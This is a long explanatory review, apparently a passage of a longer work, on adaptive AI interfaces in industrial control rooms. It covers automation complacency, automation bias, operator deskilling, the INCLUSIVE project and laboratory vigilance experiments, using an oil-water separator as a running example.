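# Adaptive AI in industrial operator interfaces: human oversight, automation complacency and loss of skill

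## What an adaptive industrial interface does and what the operator is there for

A human-machine interface (HMI) is the set of screens, alarms and controls through which an operator monitors and operates a machine or an industrial process. It may take up a whole control room in a refinery or power station, or be a single touchscreen on a factory machine. Most of these interfaces show everyone the same thing. Villani, Sabattini and colleagues (2019), in *A General Methodology for Adapting Industrial HMIs to Human Operators*, call the standard industrial HMI static and say that operator logins, where they exist, unlock some functions or record who did what. An adaptive interface changes automatically according to the user, the task or the state of the process. Some use machine learning, in which software derives part of its behaviour from data.

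Designers hope that an adaptive interface will keep operators from being overwhelmed by data and let less experienced people do skilled work. But a plant also relies on its operators to catch the automation's mistakes, and an interface that selects and ranks information and diagnoses problems takes over some of the checking they do to catch them. How much this matters depends on the operator's role.

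### An oil-water separator and the person watching it

An oil-water separator is a closed vessel that receives the mixture flowing from oil wells and lets gravity sort it: gas leaves at the top, water at the bottom and oil in between. Suppose that the liquid in one such vessel should stand at 50 per cent of its height. If it rises much higher, liquid enters the gas line, where it can wreck a compressor or reach the flare and fall as burning oil. Four layers act on the level (the figures are illustrative):

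- A level controller reads a sensor and opens the outlet valve further when the level rises above 50 per cent, or closes it when the level falls.
- A warning alarm sounds in the control room at 70 per cent.
- The operator finds the cause and acts on it.
- An automatic trip shuts the inlet at 85 per cent. It has its own sensor, logic and valve, and engineers call such a separate protective system a safety instrumented system.

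Apart from the operator, all of this is conventional automation. In normal running, the operator rarely touches the valve and instead scans trends, compares the flow into and out of the vessel, changes set points when production changes, and arranges maintenance. Öberg's thesis on safety-critical process industries, *When Interfaces Adapt* (2026), describes this as a shift from direct control to supervision.

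The operator has more to do during a disturbance. Suppose a surge of liquid arrives from the wells. The controller opens the outlet valve fully, but the level keeps rising and the alarm sounds. The operator has to work out whether the cause is the surge, a jammed valve or a blockage downstream, because throttling the wells fixes a surge but only delays the other two problems. If the operator doesn't correct the problem in time, the safety trip stops production, and restarting carries its own hazards.

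The hardest case is when the automation itself fails. Suppose the level sensor sticks at 50 per cent. The controller has no deviation to correct, the alarm stays silent because it uses the same sensor, and the vessel fills. An operator can still notice that more liquid is going in than coming out, switch the controller to manual and hold the level by hand using other readings. Cases like this underlie Bainbridge's argument that a more advanced control system can make the operator's contribution more crucial. Bernabei and Costantino (2024) recount this argument in *Adaptive Automation*, their review of 181 documents.

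Success here depends on situation awareness, which is knowing the present state of the process, what it means and what will happen next. On the separator, that means reading a level of 62 per cent, understanding that it is rising because inflow exceeds outflow, and expecting the alarm in about four minutes. The three parts follow the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022) use in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, their review of interfaces that adapt to mental state.

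Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant. For example, after months of faultless level control, an operator stops comparing inflow with outflow and so misses a stuck sensor. Bernabei and Costantino define complacency more loosely, as belief in and reliance on automation. The narrower definition is more practical because an observer can record which readings an operator checked but cannot see a belief.

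Automation bias is a different lapse, in which the operator follows an automated recommendation, or takes the lack of one to mean that nothing is wrong, instead of checking the evidence. Suppose the control room has a decision support system, software that diagnoses a disturbance and recommends actions. It attributes the rising level to a surge and recommends cutting the flow from the wells. The operator complies without looking at the valve reading, which would have shown that the outlet had jammed.

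Deskilling is the loss of an ability through disuse, or the failure to acquire it because the machine does the work. For example, an operator who has not controlled a liquid level by hand for two years opens the valve too far, then closes it too far, making the level swing until the safety trip activates.

### What changes, and who decides

The literature uses "adaptive" loosely to cover several arrangements. Bernabei and Costantino sort them by who has the authority to start a change. The operator has that authority in an adaptable system, the machine has it in an adaptive system, and it can move between them in a hybrid. A separator operator who opens a larger level trend from a menu is using an adaptable interface. If the interface enlarges the trend automatically when inflow surges, it is adaptive.

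Bernabei and Costantino report that adaptable automation is associated with better acceptance, more well-calibrated trust and greater situation awareness, but they also note doubts about its use in complex and critical work. Hinss and colleagues prefer adaptive systems when the operator's mental state triggers the change, because an adaptable system relies on tired operators to recognise how tired they are.

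Adaptive systems also differ in what they alter. The consequences for supervision depend heavily on this, as the separator shows.

| What changes | On the separator | What the operator might then miss |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and detail | The level trend fills half the screen when inflow surges | A reading that has moved or disappeared |
| Alarm priority | Minor alarms drop out of the list while the level is high | A minor alarm that points to the cause |
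| Advice | A panel names a jammed valve as the likely cause and suggests a remedy | A cause that the software left out |
| Control | The automation takes over the valve when the operator responds slowly, and hands it back later | Who has the valve at this moment |

The last row is adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during operation. The other rows nominally keep that division fixed.

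The benefit and danger of adaptation are most closely linked in alarm handling. Villani and colleagues recommend hiding low-priority alarms from a user in cognitive difficulty, so that the user can concentrate on the critical ones. Hinss and colleagues cite work that gives this some support. In the chemical plants studied, an alarm appeared about every two minutes, often enough that operators might disregard a real one, and suppressing alarms helped. But somebody has to rank the alarms beforehand, and a "valve not in expected position" alarm on the separator may rank low in normal operation yet be all the operator needs to diagnose a fault when something goes wrong.

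An adaptive interface can change in response to the state of the process, a profile of the user, a log of the user's actions, or signals from the user's eyes and body. Process triggers are the simplest. Airbus aircraft suppress non-critical alarms during take-off and landing, whoever is flying. *Adaptive HMI for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Kingsley, Mieses and Jenkins, describes a prototype whose keys are small screens that change with the state of the system. A profile trigger might give a novice more guidance than an expert from login.

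Software can also infer the operator's condition from interaction logs. In one experiment that Hinss and colleagues review, six of fifteen measures of mouse and keyboard use, among them typing errors and the time between clicks, could distinguish mental fatigue. Body signals such as pupil size, heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity could give the most direct view of strain, but they are also the most difficult to use. Bernabei and Costantino note that the instruments can be costly and intrusive, and that the critical thresholds differ from person to person. They judge triggers based on external events more practicable in factories. A process trigger doesn't require an estimate of the operator's mental state, which removes one source of error.

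### How an interface learns

An interface that learns in service repeats four steps. It first collects data, which for a separator are the level and flows, the operator's clicks and perhaps the operator's pulse from a wristband. It then uses these data to estimate something that no sensor measures directly, such as whether the operator is overloaded or needs the inlet trend. Next it selects a change, such as hiding twelve minor alarms and enlarging the level trend. Finally it records how soon the operator acted, whether the operator reopened the hidden list and whether the level returned to normal, and adjusts the estimate or the choice for next time.

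Errors can enter at every step. Villani, Sabattini and colleagues (2021) list known risks of adaptive interfaces in *A User Study for the Evaluation of Adaptive Interaction Systems*, including misread needs, disruption from the change itself, and users not knowing when or how the screen will change. The last step adds another risk, because designers must decide what counts as a good response. If they score how quickly operators acknowledge alarms, the software will come to favour screens that prompt quick clicks, whether or not anyone looked for the cause.

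*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of research on sensing workers and adapting their work, proposes a somewhat different loop: sense, decide, explain, feedback. The system would explain each decision in terms a worker can act on, and the worker could accept it, override it or negotiate. This feedback gives the worker a say in the decision but does not necessarily retrain the software.

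Many systems called "adaptive" never update themselves. Some follow fixed rules, such as enlarging the trend when inflow passes a set value. Others use a model that engineers trained once on past data and then froze. Such a model may be hard to explain, but it gives the same output for the same inputs until someone installs a new version, so tests done before release still apply. A system that keeps learning may behave differently in March than it did in January under identical conditions. The January test then no longer covers it, and the operator's sense of when to rely on it is also out of date.

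### INCLUSIVE: fitting the machine to the worker

The best-documented attempt to build an adaptive industrial interface is INCLUSIVE, a project funded by the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme. It was prompted by the exclusion of workers rather than by safety, and aimed to make industrial machines usable by elderly, disabled and inexperienced people while raising satisfaction and efficiency for everyone. In *Methodological Approach for the Design of a Complex Inclusive Human-Machine System*, Sabattini, Villani and colleagues (2017) examined woodworking machines in small workshops, a robot cell for bending metal panels and a labelling unit at a bottling company. The woodworking interface identified faults but did not explain how to fix them. Operators of the robot cell needed programming skills even to recover from a faulty photocell. New operators of the labelling unit were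 afraid of damaging it, especially when a supervisor was nearby.

Villani, Sabattini and colleagues (2021), in *The INCLUSIVE System*, describe a system with three modules. The Measure module profiles the worker with a questionnaire on experience, computer skills and eyesight, then tracks heart rate and skin conductance through a wristband and records performance over time. The Adapt module changes what information the HMI presents, how it presents that information and what means the worker uses to interact with it. The Teach module lets the worker practise on a virtual copy of the machine and gives step-by-step help at the real one.

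The woodworking machine's interface had three levels, for expert users, basic users and users with special needs. Experts picked cutting tools quickly by code, basic users chose them through guided steps, and the third level showed one choice at a time in large pictures. When measured strain passed a threshold the designers had set for that person, the interface offered to drop one level, and the worker could return once the strain had eased. The strain estimate came from a model the project had trained and validated on 25 people under mental load. INCLUSIVE therefore combines a model trained in advance with fixed rules. It is also partly an adaptable system, because the worker has to accept the change.

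The trials involved 53 workers in real production settings at three firms. A fleet of laser-guided warehouse vehicles had replaced the labelling unit. About 79 per cent of participants were satisfied or very satisfied, though more than 30 per cent found the amount of information rather excessive. Only the woodworking trial, with 18 employees, compared the new interface with the old one. Loading the tools took an average of 214 seconds with the new interface and 223 with the old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mistakes fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per person, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Clearing a "spindle not locked" fault took 333 seconds instead of 1,098.

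That last gain is large, but it is weak evidence that adaptation helped, because the old interface gave no guidance on the fault and the experimenters recorded the full 30 minutes for anyone who gave up. A good static help page might have achieved a similar gain. The project's summary figure of 36.9 per cent less time matches the average for the two tasks, and the time for one of them barely changed.

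Contrary to the researchers' expectations, workers whose body signals suggested more strain tended to report more satisfaction. Villani and colleagues suggest that the signals reflected activation by something new rather than harmful stress, and recommend repeating the measurements after 6 or 12 months. If they are right, an interface that simplifies the screen when those signals cross a threshold could do so for a worker who is alert and interested.

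The vehicle fleet is the most informative of the three cases about supervision. Expert operators could explore every technical reading and postpone or add maintenance. Non-experts saw only the tasks assigned to them, with a prompt when they had to act. The restricted view lets non-experts do useful work sooner, but it also hides the raw trends that might teach them to judge the state of the fleet. The trials did not test what any worker could do later without the guidance.

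### What is on sale and in use

Most of the visible activity in 2025 and 2026 is in tools that advise the operator. *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026), from Emerson, a large maker of control systems, describes tools that help operators find system knowledge, understand potential issues and work more efficiently while the operators remain in control. By that description, the tools are decision support. Their answers may vary with the question and the plant data, but that alone does not make the interface adaptive, because the screens, the alarm list and the division of work can stay the same.

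A master's thesis from Aalborg University, *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), likewise reports that decision support built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, is moving into energy-sector control rooms. However, *On human terms*, a feature from the Norwegian offshore safety regulator Havtil, describes how the oil company Equinor tested an AI control-room assistant with operators in a simulator, found its decisions not reliable enough and stopped the project.

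Very little of this is adaptive in the strict sense. Fixed rules that suppress alarms or unlock functions by login are established practice, and AI advice is starting to be used. Interfaces that sense the operator's condition and change in response are still mostly at the prototype or trial stage. Bernabei and Costantino found that practical applications of adaptive automation in manufacturing were still scarce and were mostly in assembly work, not process control. Two years later, Pereira and colleagues found no publicly documented and validated system that combined live sensing of workers, adaptive operating decisions and feedback from the workers. Their search covered peer-reviewed work on shop-floor operations and excluded proprietary products, so a manufacturer may have built such a system without publishing it.

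## How adaptation could weaken or strengthen supervision: the theory

Few adaptive interfaces are in service, so most reasons to expect harm or benefit from them come from theories about other systems. The oldest theories concern conventional automation in process plants and aircraft, and newer ones concern AI in general. Whether they apply to an interface that learns from its operator is largely untested in working plants.

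### Hard cases without practice

The best-known argument comes from *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). In it, a designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, and also has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Takeovers usually happen when something is wrong with the process, so they require unusual actions. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation tends to reduce their skill and add to their workload.

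Operators lose manual skill first. After months of only watching, an operator can no longer judge precisely how far to move a valve and when. When the separator's level then swings, the operator cannot tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy, and each further correction adds to the workload.

Automation also weakens operators' ability to diagnose problems. Bainbridge argues that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice does little to replace this experience. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

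Even a skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process that includes predictions and decisions as well as readings. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. An operator who has been watching passively and has a minute to respond must act without it. People who have been watching a task take it over more slowly and less well than people who have been performing it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

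Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but someone must then notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes decisions faster and from more data than a person can handle, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

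Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and concerns conventional automation. Later research gives its argument some support. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and listed loss of process knowledge through inactivity among the long-term effects of successful automation. They note that this research mostly covers tasks that involve sensing and moving, often in emergencies, and question how far it applies to office work. Control rooms involve both kinds of work, since steadying a level by hand resembles the tasks studied, while working out why the level is rising is closer to knowledge work, which the research covers less well.

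People remember information better when they have had to work out its meaning. Bainbridge therefore speculated that operators may learn less about how a process works if a display presents it so well that they take it in without thinking. If she is right, an adaptive display could cause deskilling even though the operator still makes every control action.

### Competition for attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of automation complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately, and proposed a single model of both, centred on attention. Complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Checking an automated task that nearly always goes well rarely reveals a problem, so the operator attends instead to work that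 will not get done otherwise.

Automation bias has a similar explanation. A recommendation supplies an answer before the operator has examined the evidence, so the operator looks at less of it, or looks at a contrary reading without taking it in. Every uneventful shift strengthens this habit because skipping checks has had no visible consequences. Noticing a failure weakens the habit.

The studies behind Parasuraman and Manzey's account used conventional automation and fixed decision aids. The account concerns operators who have too much else to do, so it suggests a different remedy from the vigilance argument, which concerns operators who have too little. Extra tasks might help a bored operator but would make a busy operator's checking worse. An adaptive interface would have to distinguish the two conditions, and an operator who is not looking at the level trend may be in either.

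### When sparse checking is rational

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency" because it blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design". They wrote this in 2000, in a passage that the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance quotes in *Complacency*. An operator who monitors many instruments should look less often at those that rarely go wrong. Even the best possible schedule will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove that the operator was careless.

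The more reliable a decision support system is, the more checking an operator must do to find each error. Suppose that checking one piece of advice against the raw readings takes two minutes. If the advice is wrong once in 20 times, an operator who checks everything spends 40 minutes for each error found. If it is wrong once in 1,000 times, the operator spends 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, which is 50 times as long.

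Whether the 33 hours are worth spending depends on what an error costs. If *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the loss that the operator then avoids and *c* the cost of the check, checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that a check takes two minutes of an operator's time, which costs €2, and always catches an error if there is one. If one check in 1,000 finds an error, checking saves money when an uncaught error would cost more than €2,000. If the error would stop production at a cost of €50,000, each check saves an average of €50. Checking only occasionally would then be a poor policy for the plant, however tedious the checks are.

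But a check is more of a burden at some times than at others. In the separator example, the operator expected an alarm in about four minutes, so a two-minute check would use half of that time. The operator may also have to do the tedious checking while the company bears any loss from a missed error. An operator who skips checks to keep up with other work may be responding sensibly to the workload managers have set.

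High reliability also makes errors harder to guard against. *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car decides correctly 99 per cent of the time, the driver has to intervene daily and stays alert. At 99.99 per cent, the driver has to prevent a crash on one day in 100, and watching feels pointless on the other 99. The second car makes fewer errors, but a driver who has relaxed may fail to catch one in time to prevent a crash.

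To call an operator complacent, an investigator needs a standard for how often the operator should have looked. Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate one for a flight-simulation task in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. The best rate of looking was the same for more and less reliable automation. That result follows partly from their scoring, which used the percentage of failures missed, so missing two out of two counted the same as missing seven out of seven. If they had used the number of failures missed, the less reliable automation would have warranted more attention. Defining complacency as checking less than possible failures warrant raises the same difficulty, because someone must first decide how serious those failures are.

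### Knowing where the errors are

Checking only a little of the system's advice is more rational if operators know when errors are likely. Suppose that half the errors of the system that errs once in 1,000 times occur during start-ups, which account for only 2 per cent of its advice. It then errs once in 40 times during start-ups, and finding an error takes 80 minutes of checking on average. At other times, finding one takes about 65 hours. A well-informed operator would check nearly everything during start-ups and very little in steady running.

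This depends on the operator's mental model, a working understanding of what the system does and where it fails. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Mica Endsley (2023) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI by explaining why such a model is hard to form and keep. Software built through machine learning has no readable rules, so even its developers may not know which features of a situation determine its output. Users have to infer its limits from experience and often get them wrong. Software that keeps learning makes this harder, because users may not notice that its limits have changed.

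Endsley also argues that more capable AI makes people less likely to act cautiously when they understand a situation poorly. People who know that they have lost track of a situation slow down, look around and take care. However, people judge their own situation awareness badly, and a capable system gives them few signs that their awareness is poor. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 per cent reported more complacency.

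Her other ironies concern AI's limited intelligence, its hidden biases, and fluent language that makes unreliable answers sound trustworthy. The claim about limited intelligence is now the most dated, because AI has become far more capable since 2023. Her arguments about understanding and compensation do not depend on that claim. If they are right, supervision will become harder as systems improve, as long as the systems still make some errors that a person must catch.

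Endsley's paper covers AI broadly and draws much of its evidence from cars and aircraft. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, she applies the argument to high-risk industry and calls for testing how people interact with a system, as well as testing for software errors. Her paper recommends repeating such tests with users before each changed version goes into service, which would be hard to do with an interface that adjusts itself during a shift.

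### What learning from the operator adds

An interface that learns from its operator could weaken supervision in several other ways. For industrial plants, these are still inferences from research on conventional automation and AI in general.

A changing layout can disrupt the way operators have learned to scan a screen. Experienced operators check a familiar screen in a practised order, and an odd reading stands out partly because they know where to find it and what it usually looks like. If the software moves the outlet flow reading when inflow surges, the operator must search for it when time is shortest. In 1981 the engineer William Rouse suggested that a computer might identify the kind of skill an operator was using and change the display to suit. Bainbridge replied that nobody knew how much such changes would confuse operators who did not control them. She added that operators take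 time to move from monitoring to controlling even when they choose the moment. Operators can learn a fixed rule for moving readings, but if the software keeps revising the rule, what they have learned soon goes out of date.

A selective display can hide contrary evidence. Suppose that the software in the earlier example, which mistakes a jammed outlet valve for a surge, also enlarges the inflow trend and drops the valve alarm from the main list. Endsley notes that people tend to anchor on a recommendation and then look for information that confirms or refutes it. This display makes the confirming trend easier to find than the alarm that refutes it. An operator who checks conscientiously may still approve the wrong diagnosis, because the same software produced the diagnosis and selected the evidence shown with it.

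This differs from complacency, and urging the operator to be more careful would not fix it. A better remedy is to keep some information outside the software's control. Bainbridge recommended a permanent source for each kind of information that operators cannot easily work out from another kind, and warned against making them switch between displays while making a single decision. For the separator, that could mean keeping the level, both flows and the valve position in fixed places whatever else changes.

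The interface also becomes a second system to monitor. Besides monitoring the separator, the operator has to work out what the software has changed, why, and whether it still controls anything. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. Vu and colleagues report that automation can raise mental workload at first and that the extra load falls as people learn the system. If the system keeps changing, part of that extra load may keep returning.

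The most distinctive effect of learning is to make the operator's behaviour the standard for the software. An operator who seldom opens the valve-position display leaves a record suggesting that nobody needs it. The interface then shows it less prominently, and the operator opens it even less. The operator is supposed to correct the software's mistakes, but here the software reproduces a gap in the operator's checking.

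### How an important alarm could disappear

Such a loop could arise when software sets alarm priority. Suppose the software scores each alarm by how often operators act after it sounds, and moves any alarm that scores below 10 per cent to a secondary list. The "valve not in expected position" alarm sounds 200 times. Operators acknowledge it every time but act after only 10 of them, so it scores 5 per cent and the software moves it to the secondary list.

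Operators now notice only one in ten of these alarms. If they still act on 5 per cent of those they notice, the software records an action after only 0.5 per cent of all the alarms. The score has fallen tenfold although the alarm is exactly as important as before. In general,

recorded score = chance that operators notice the alarm × chance that they act once they have noticed it

Months later the valve begins to stick, and the alarm now requires action one time in four. It would score 25 per cent on the main list, well above the limit, but the demotion has removed most of the evidence that could have reversed it, so the alarm scores only 2.5 per cent and stays on the secondary list.

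A more careful design would count only the alarms that operators had seen. That removes the false drop in the score, but the software then needs ten times as many alarms to collect the same number of observations, and it collects none if the secondary list is hidden altogether.

The first step is also faulty, because operators may acknowledge an important alarm without acting on it. ABS Group's *Unrealistic Monitoring Requirement*, an entry in a guide to the causes of incidents, gives the example of an operator who acknowledged a tank-level alarm and meant to return to it. Another system's alarm needed immediate attention, and the tank overflowed. Software that judged alarms only by whether operators acted promptly would have classed the tank alarm as unnecessary. The log would look the same if an operator read a useful alarm, checked the valve and rightly decided to leave it alone.

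This loop is an inference from how such software could learn, and its numbers are illustrative. Designers could interrupt it by returning demoted alarms to the main list at random intervals, judging alarms by what later happened in the process, or barring the software from demoting any alarm that helps to diagnose a serious fault. Software that engineers trained once and then froze cannot sustain the loop by itself, though a new version trained on the same logs could continue it.

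### The case for adaptation

The same facts about attention also support an argument for adaptive systems. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when work demands little, an idea they call Malleable Attentional Resources Theory. If they are right, when an alarm sounds on a quiet shift, the operator has less attention available and is directing it to the wrong place. A clearer alarm would help only partly, and the plant would need to keep the workload from falling so low.

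Adaptive automation could strengthen supervision by handing work back to the operator. During a quiet shift, it might ask the operator to control the separator level by hand for 20 minutes, with the automatic controller ready to take over again. This would exercise manual skill and refresh the operator's understanding of the process. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was not possible. Computer modelling also offers some support. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) simulates an operator with a network of simple connected units and accounts for both the basic complacency effect and the effect of returning control from time to time. It supports the idea that one learning process could explain both, but it models earlier findings and does not show what would happen in a plant.

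During a disturbance, an adaptive system could instead take work away. If competing tasks draw attention from the automation, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue, removing some of them should free attention for checking it. Bainbridge describes an arrangement that Chu and Rouse published in 1979. The computer took over decisions when the operator was controlling manually and had one other task waiting, or when an autopilot was in control and three tasks were waiting. Like a process trigger, this rule didn't require an estimate of the operator's mental state.

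Adaptation could also tailor practice to each operator. If logs showed that one operator had not controlled a level by hand since March and another had never diagnosed a stuck sensor, the system could schedule the exercise each of them needed, whereas a standard annual course would give both the same one. The same data might instead lead an interface to hide a reading that an operator neglects, so the result depends on whether designers treat a rarely used skill as unnecessary or as at risk of being lost.

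Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article, suggests that in some cases AI should monitor people instead of people monitoring AI, much as a spelling checker checks a writer's work. Rouse had earlier proposed, similarly, that a control-room computer track operators' eye movements to check that they were scanning the instruments properly. On the separator, software might prompt an operator who had not compared inflow with outflow for an hour. It could also withhold its diagnosis until the operator had made one, so that its advice tested the operator's judgement without anchoring it.

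The main difficulty with adaptation is timing. A fall in attention is a reason to give the operator more work, but it also means that the operator is poorly prepared to take control. Endsley therefore asks for transfers of control that leave people time to rebuild their situation awareness. Relieving an overloaded operator removes them from part of the work just when the process is behaving abnormally. Operators may also resist this relief. Bainbridge quotes an earlier observation that people left most of the assignment work to a computer when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

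The case for adaptation is therefore strongest when it removes work that doesn't help the operator understand the fault, such as paperwork or responding to a duplicate alarm. The case is weaker when adaptation takes over diagnosis or control, because the operator still gains time but loses some of the knowledge needed to use it.

### What each account predicts

Several of these accounts can be true at once, so a missed fault does not by itself favour any of them. They differ on which conditions should improve or worsen the operator's performance.

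| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost practice (Bainbridge) | Takeovers get worse the longer operators go without hands-on control, especially in unfamiliar faults | Operators who only monitor for years take over as well as those who practise |
| Competing attention (Parasuraman and Manzey) | At the same reliability, operators miss more failures when other tasks compete | Misses stay the same as competing tasks increase |
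| Rational checking (Moray and Inagaki) | Operators check more when errors are likelier, checks are quicker or consequences are worse | Checking stays sparse when it is cheap and the stakes are high |
| Outdated understanding (Endsley) | After the software changes, operators predict its errors less well but remain as confident | Operators notice the change and adjust their checks |
| Broken scanning | Operators find readings more slowly on a changing screen, even after long use | Search times become as short as on a fixed screen |
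| Hidden evidence | Operators who do check still approve wrong advice, and catch more errors with all readings in view | Restoring the readings makes no difference |
| Second system to monitor | Time spent checking the interface cancels much of the time it saves | Total workload falls and stays low |
| Alarm demotion | Alarms stay demoted after they have become important | The software restores them without outside correction |
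| Adaptive hand-back | Returning work when attention falls beats returning the same amount on a fixed timetable | The fixed timetable works as well |

The attention account and the rational-checking account are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict that operators will do little checking of a reliable system when they have other work to do. A useful test would make checks much quicker without changing the system's reliability or the operators' other tasks. If operators then checked as much as the stakes justified, the time checks took had been holding them back. If they still checked too little, the attention account would gain support.

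Testing what learning adds requires a different comparison. Two groups of operators would start with the same adaptive interface, but engineers would stop one group's copy from learning any further. Both groups would use the interface long enough for the two copies to diverge, then face the same faults. A single afternoon in a laboratory can show whether a moving display slows people down, but it leaves little time for an operator's habits and an interface's settings to affect each other.

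## Laboratory experiments on vigilance and shifting control

In experiments on complacency, a volunteer at a computer is usually responsible for several tasks at once, one of which is automated, and has to notice when the automation fails. The experimenter causes failures at set moments and counts how many the volunteer catches. On the separator, this would be like asking an operator to control the pressure by hand and plan maintenance while the level controller runs automatically, and then making the level sensor stick several times an hour.

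The advantage of this design is that the experimenter knows when every failure happened. In a working plant, a fault that goes unnoticed and does no damage may leave no record.

These experiments use either conventional automation or a computer aid that follows a script. When control or a display shifts, the timing usually depends on a timetable, a score or a fixed rule. A software menu that counts clicks comes closest to an interface that learns from its user.

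### Steady automation and missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In the study, 40 volunteers ran a simple flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The volunteers had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some volunteers, reliability stayed high or low throughout, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

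After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. When volunteers only had to monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference.

This supports the account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, in which manual tasks draw attention away from the automated one. It is weaker evidence about boredom. Reliability can alternate every ten minutes only if several malfunctions occur in each ten-minute period, so even the people with a single task had frequent malfunctions to detect. An operator on a quiet night shift may wait weeks for a comparable event.

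The result also fits the view that sparse checking can be rational. People have a reason to check automation more often after it has performed poorly for ten minutes, but when its performance stays constant, they can settle on a rate of checking and stop reconsidering it. For some of the volunteers with constant automation, performance was consistently poor, so frequent failures alone do not seem to keep people checking.

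An interface whose reliability drifts as it learns may not keep operators alert. In the simulation, a drop in reliability produced several missed malfunctions within minutes, but if a learning interface became worse at recognising one rare fault, operators might see no sign of it for months.

### Ten minutes of manual control

Three years later, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether giving a task back to people for a while would improve their monitoring. Volunteers again did tracking and fuel management by hand while automation looked after an engine-status task, this time for three 30-minute sessions. The researchers compared three arrangements:

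- Everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. The researchers called this "model-based" allocation, but in practice the change followed a timetable.
- In a "performance-based" group, volunteers took over the task at the same point only if their monitoring so far had fallen short of a set standard.
- In the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

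All the groups caught few failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. When the automation resumed after ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had received the task back caught significantly more failures than before. The schedule left 40 minutes to observe this improvement.

This is direct evidence for Bainbridge's proposed remedy, a short period of hands-on control in each shift. It is much weaker evidence for adaptation, because returning the task on a fixed timetable worked too. The experiment also compared the two methods poorly. Most people were missing failures by the 40th minute, so nearly everyone in the adaptive group would have fallen below the standard and been given the task back. The two groups may therefore have had almost the same treatment. A better test would need people whose monitoring declined at different times.

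The experiment also does not show why the manual period helped. Handling the engine task may have reminded people what a malfunction looks like, or it may simply have broken their habit of ignoring that part of the screen. Plant managers would want to know which. A prompt to compare inflow with outflow is cheaper and safer than 20 minutes of manual level control, but it will not replace manual control if the benefit comes from doing the task.

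Neither form of hand-back learned from the volunteers. The performance-based version applied the researchers' prewritten rule to each person's score.

### What triggers a change

Researchers have since tried other triggers. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal of adaptive automation as keeping a person's workload within a suitable range. The chapter cites seven studies, including the 1996 hand-back experiment, for benefits such as better performance, lower workload, improved situation awareness and maintaining skills that heavy automation would erode.

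Those benefits show that shifting work between person and machine can help, but not whether a system that monitors its operator times those shifts better than a fixed schedule does.

An adaptive system needs rules for when to change and how much to change. Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, varied both in one experiment that counted people's errors. The system transferred all or part of a function, triggered by either the person's performance or their heart rate. Studying the two rules together is sensible because a doubtful signal does less harm if it moves only a small part of the work. If a heart-rate reading wrongly indicates that the separator's operator is overloaded, taking over the record-keeping does little harm, but taking over the valve removes the operator from the process.

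Triggers based on performance are harder to use outside the laboratory, because a system can score someone's monitoring only when there are failures the person could have caught. The flight simulation supplied these every few minutes, but in a plant, months might pass without one. Engineers could insert harmless test faults, but operators would then have to treat some alarms as possible exercises.

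Body signals are always available and avoid this problem, but they are harder to interpret. In the INCLUSIVE trials, signals that looked like strain may have reflected interest in something new.

### Wrong advice and practice with errors

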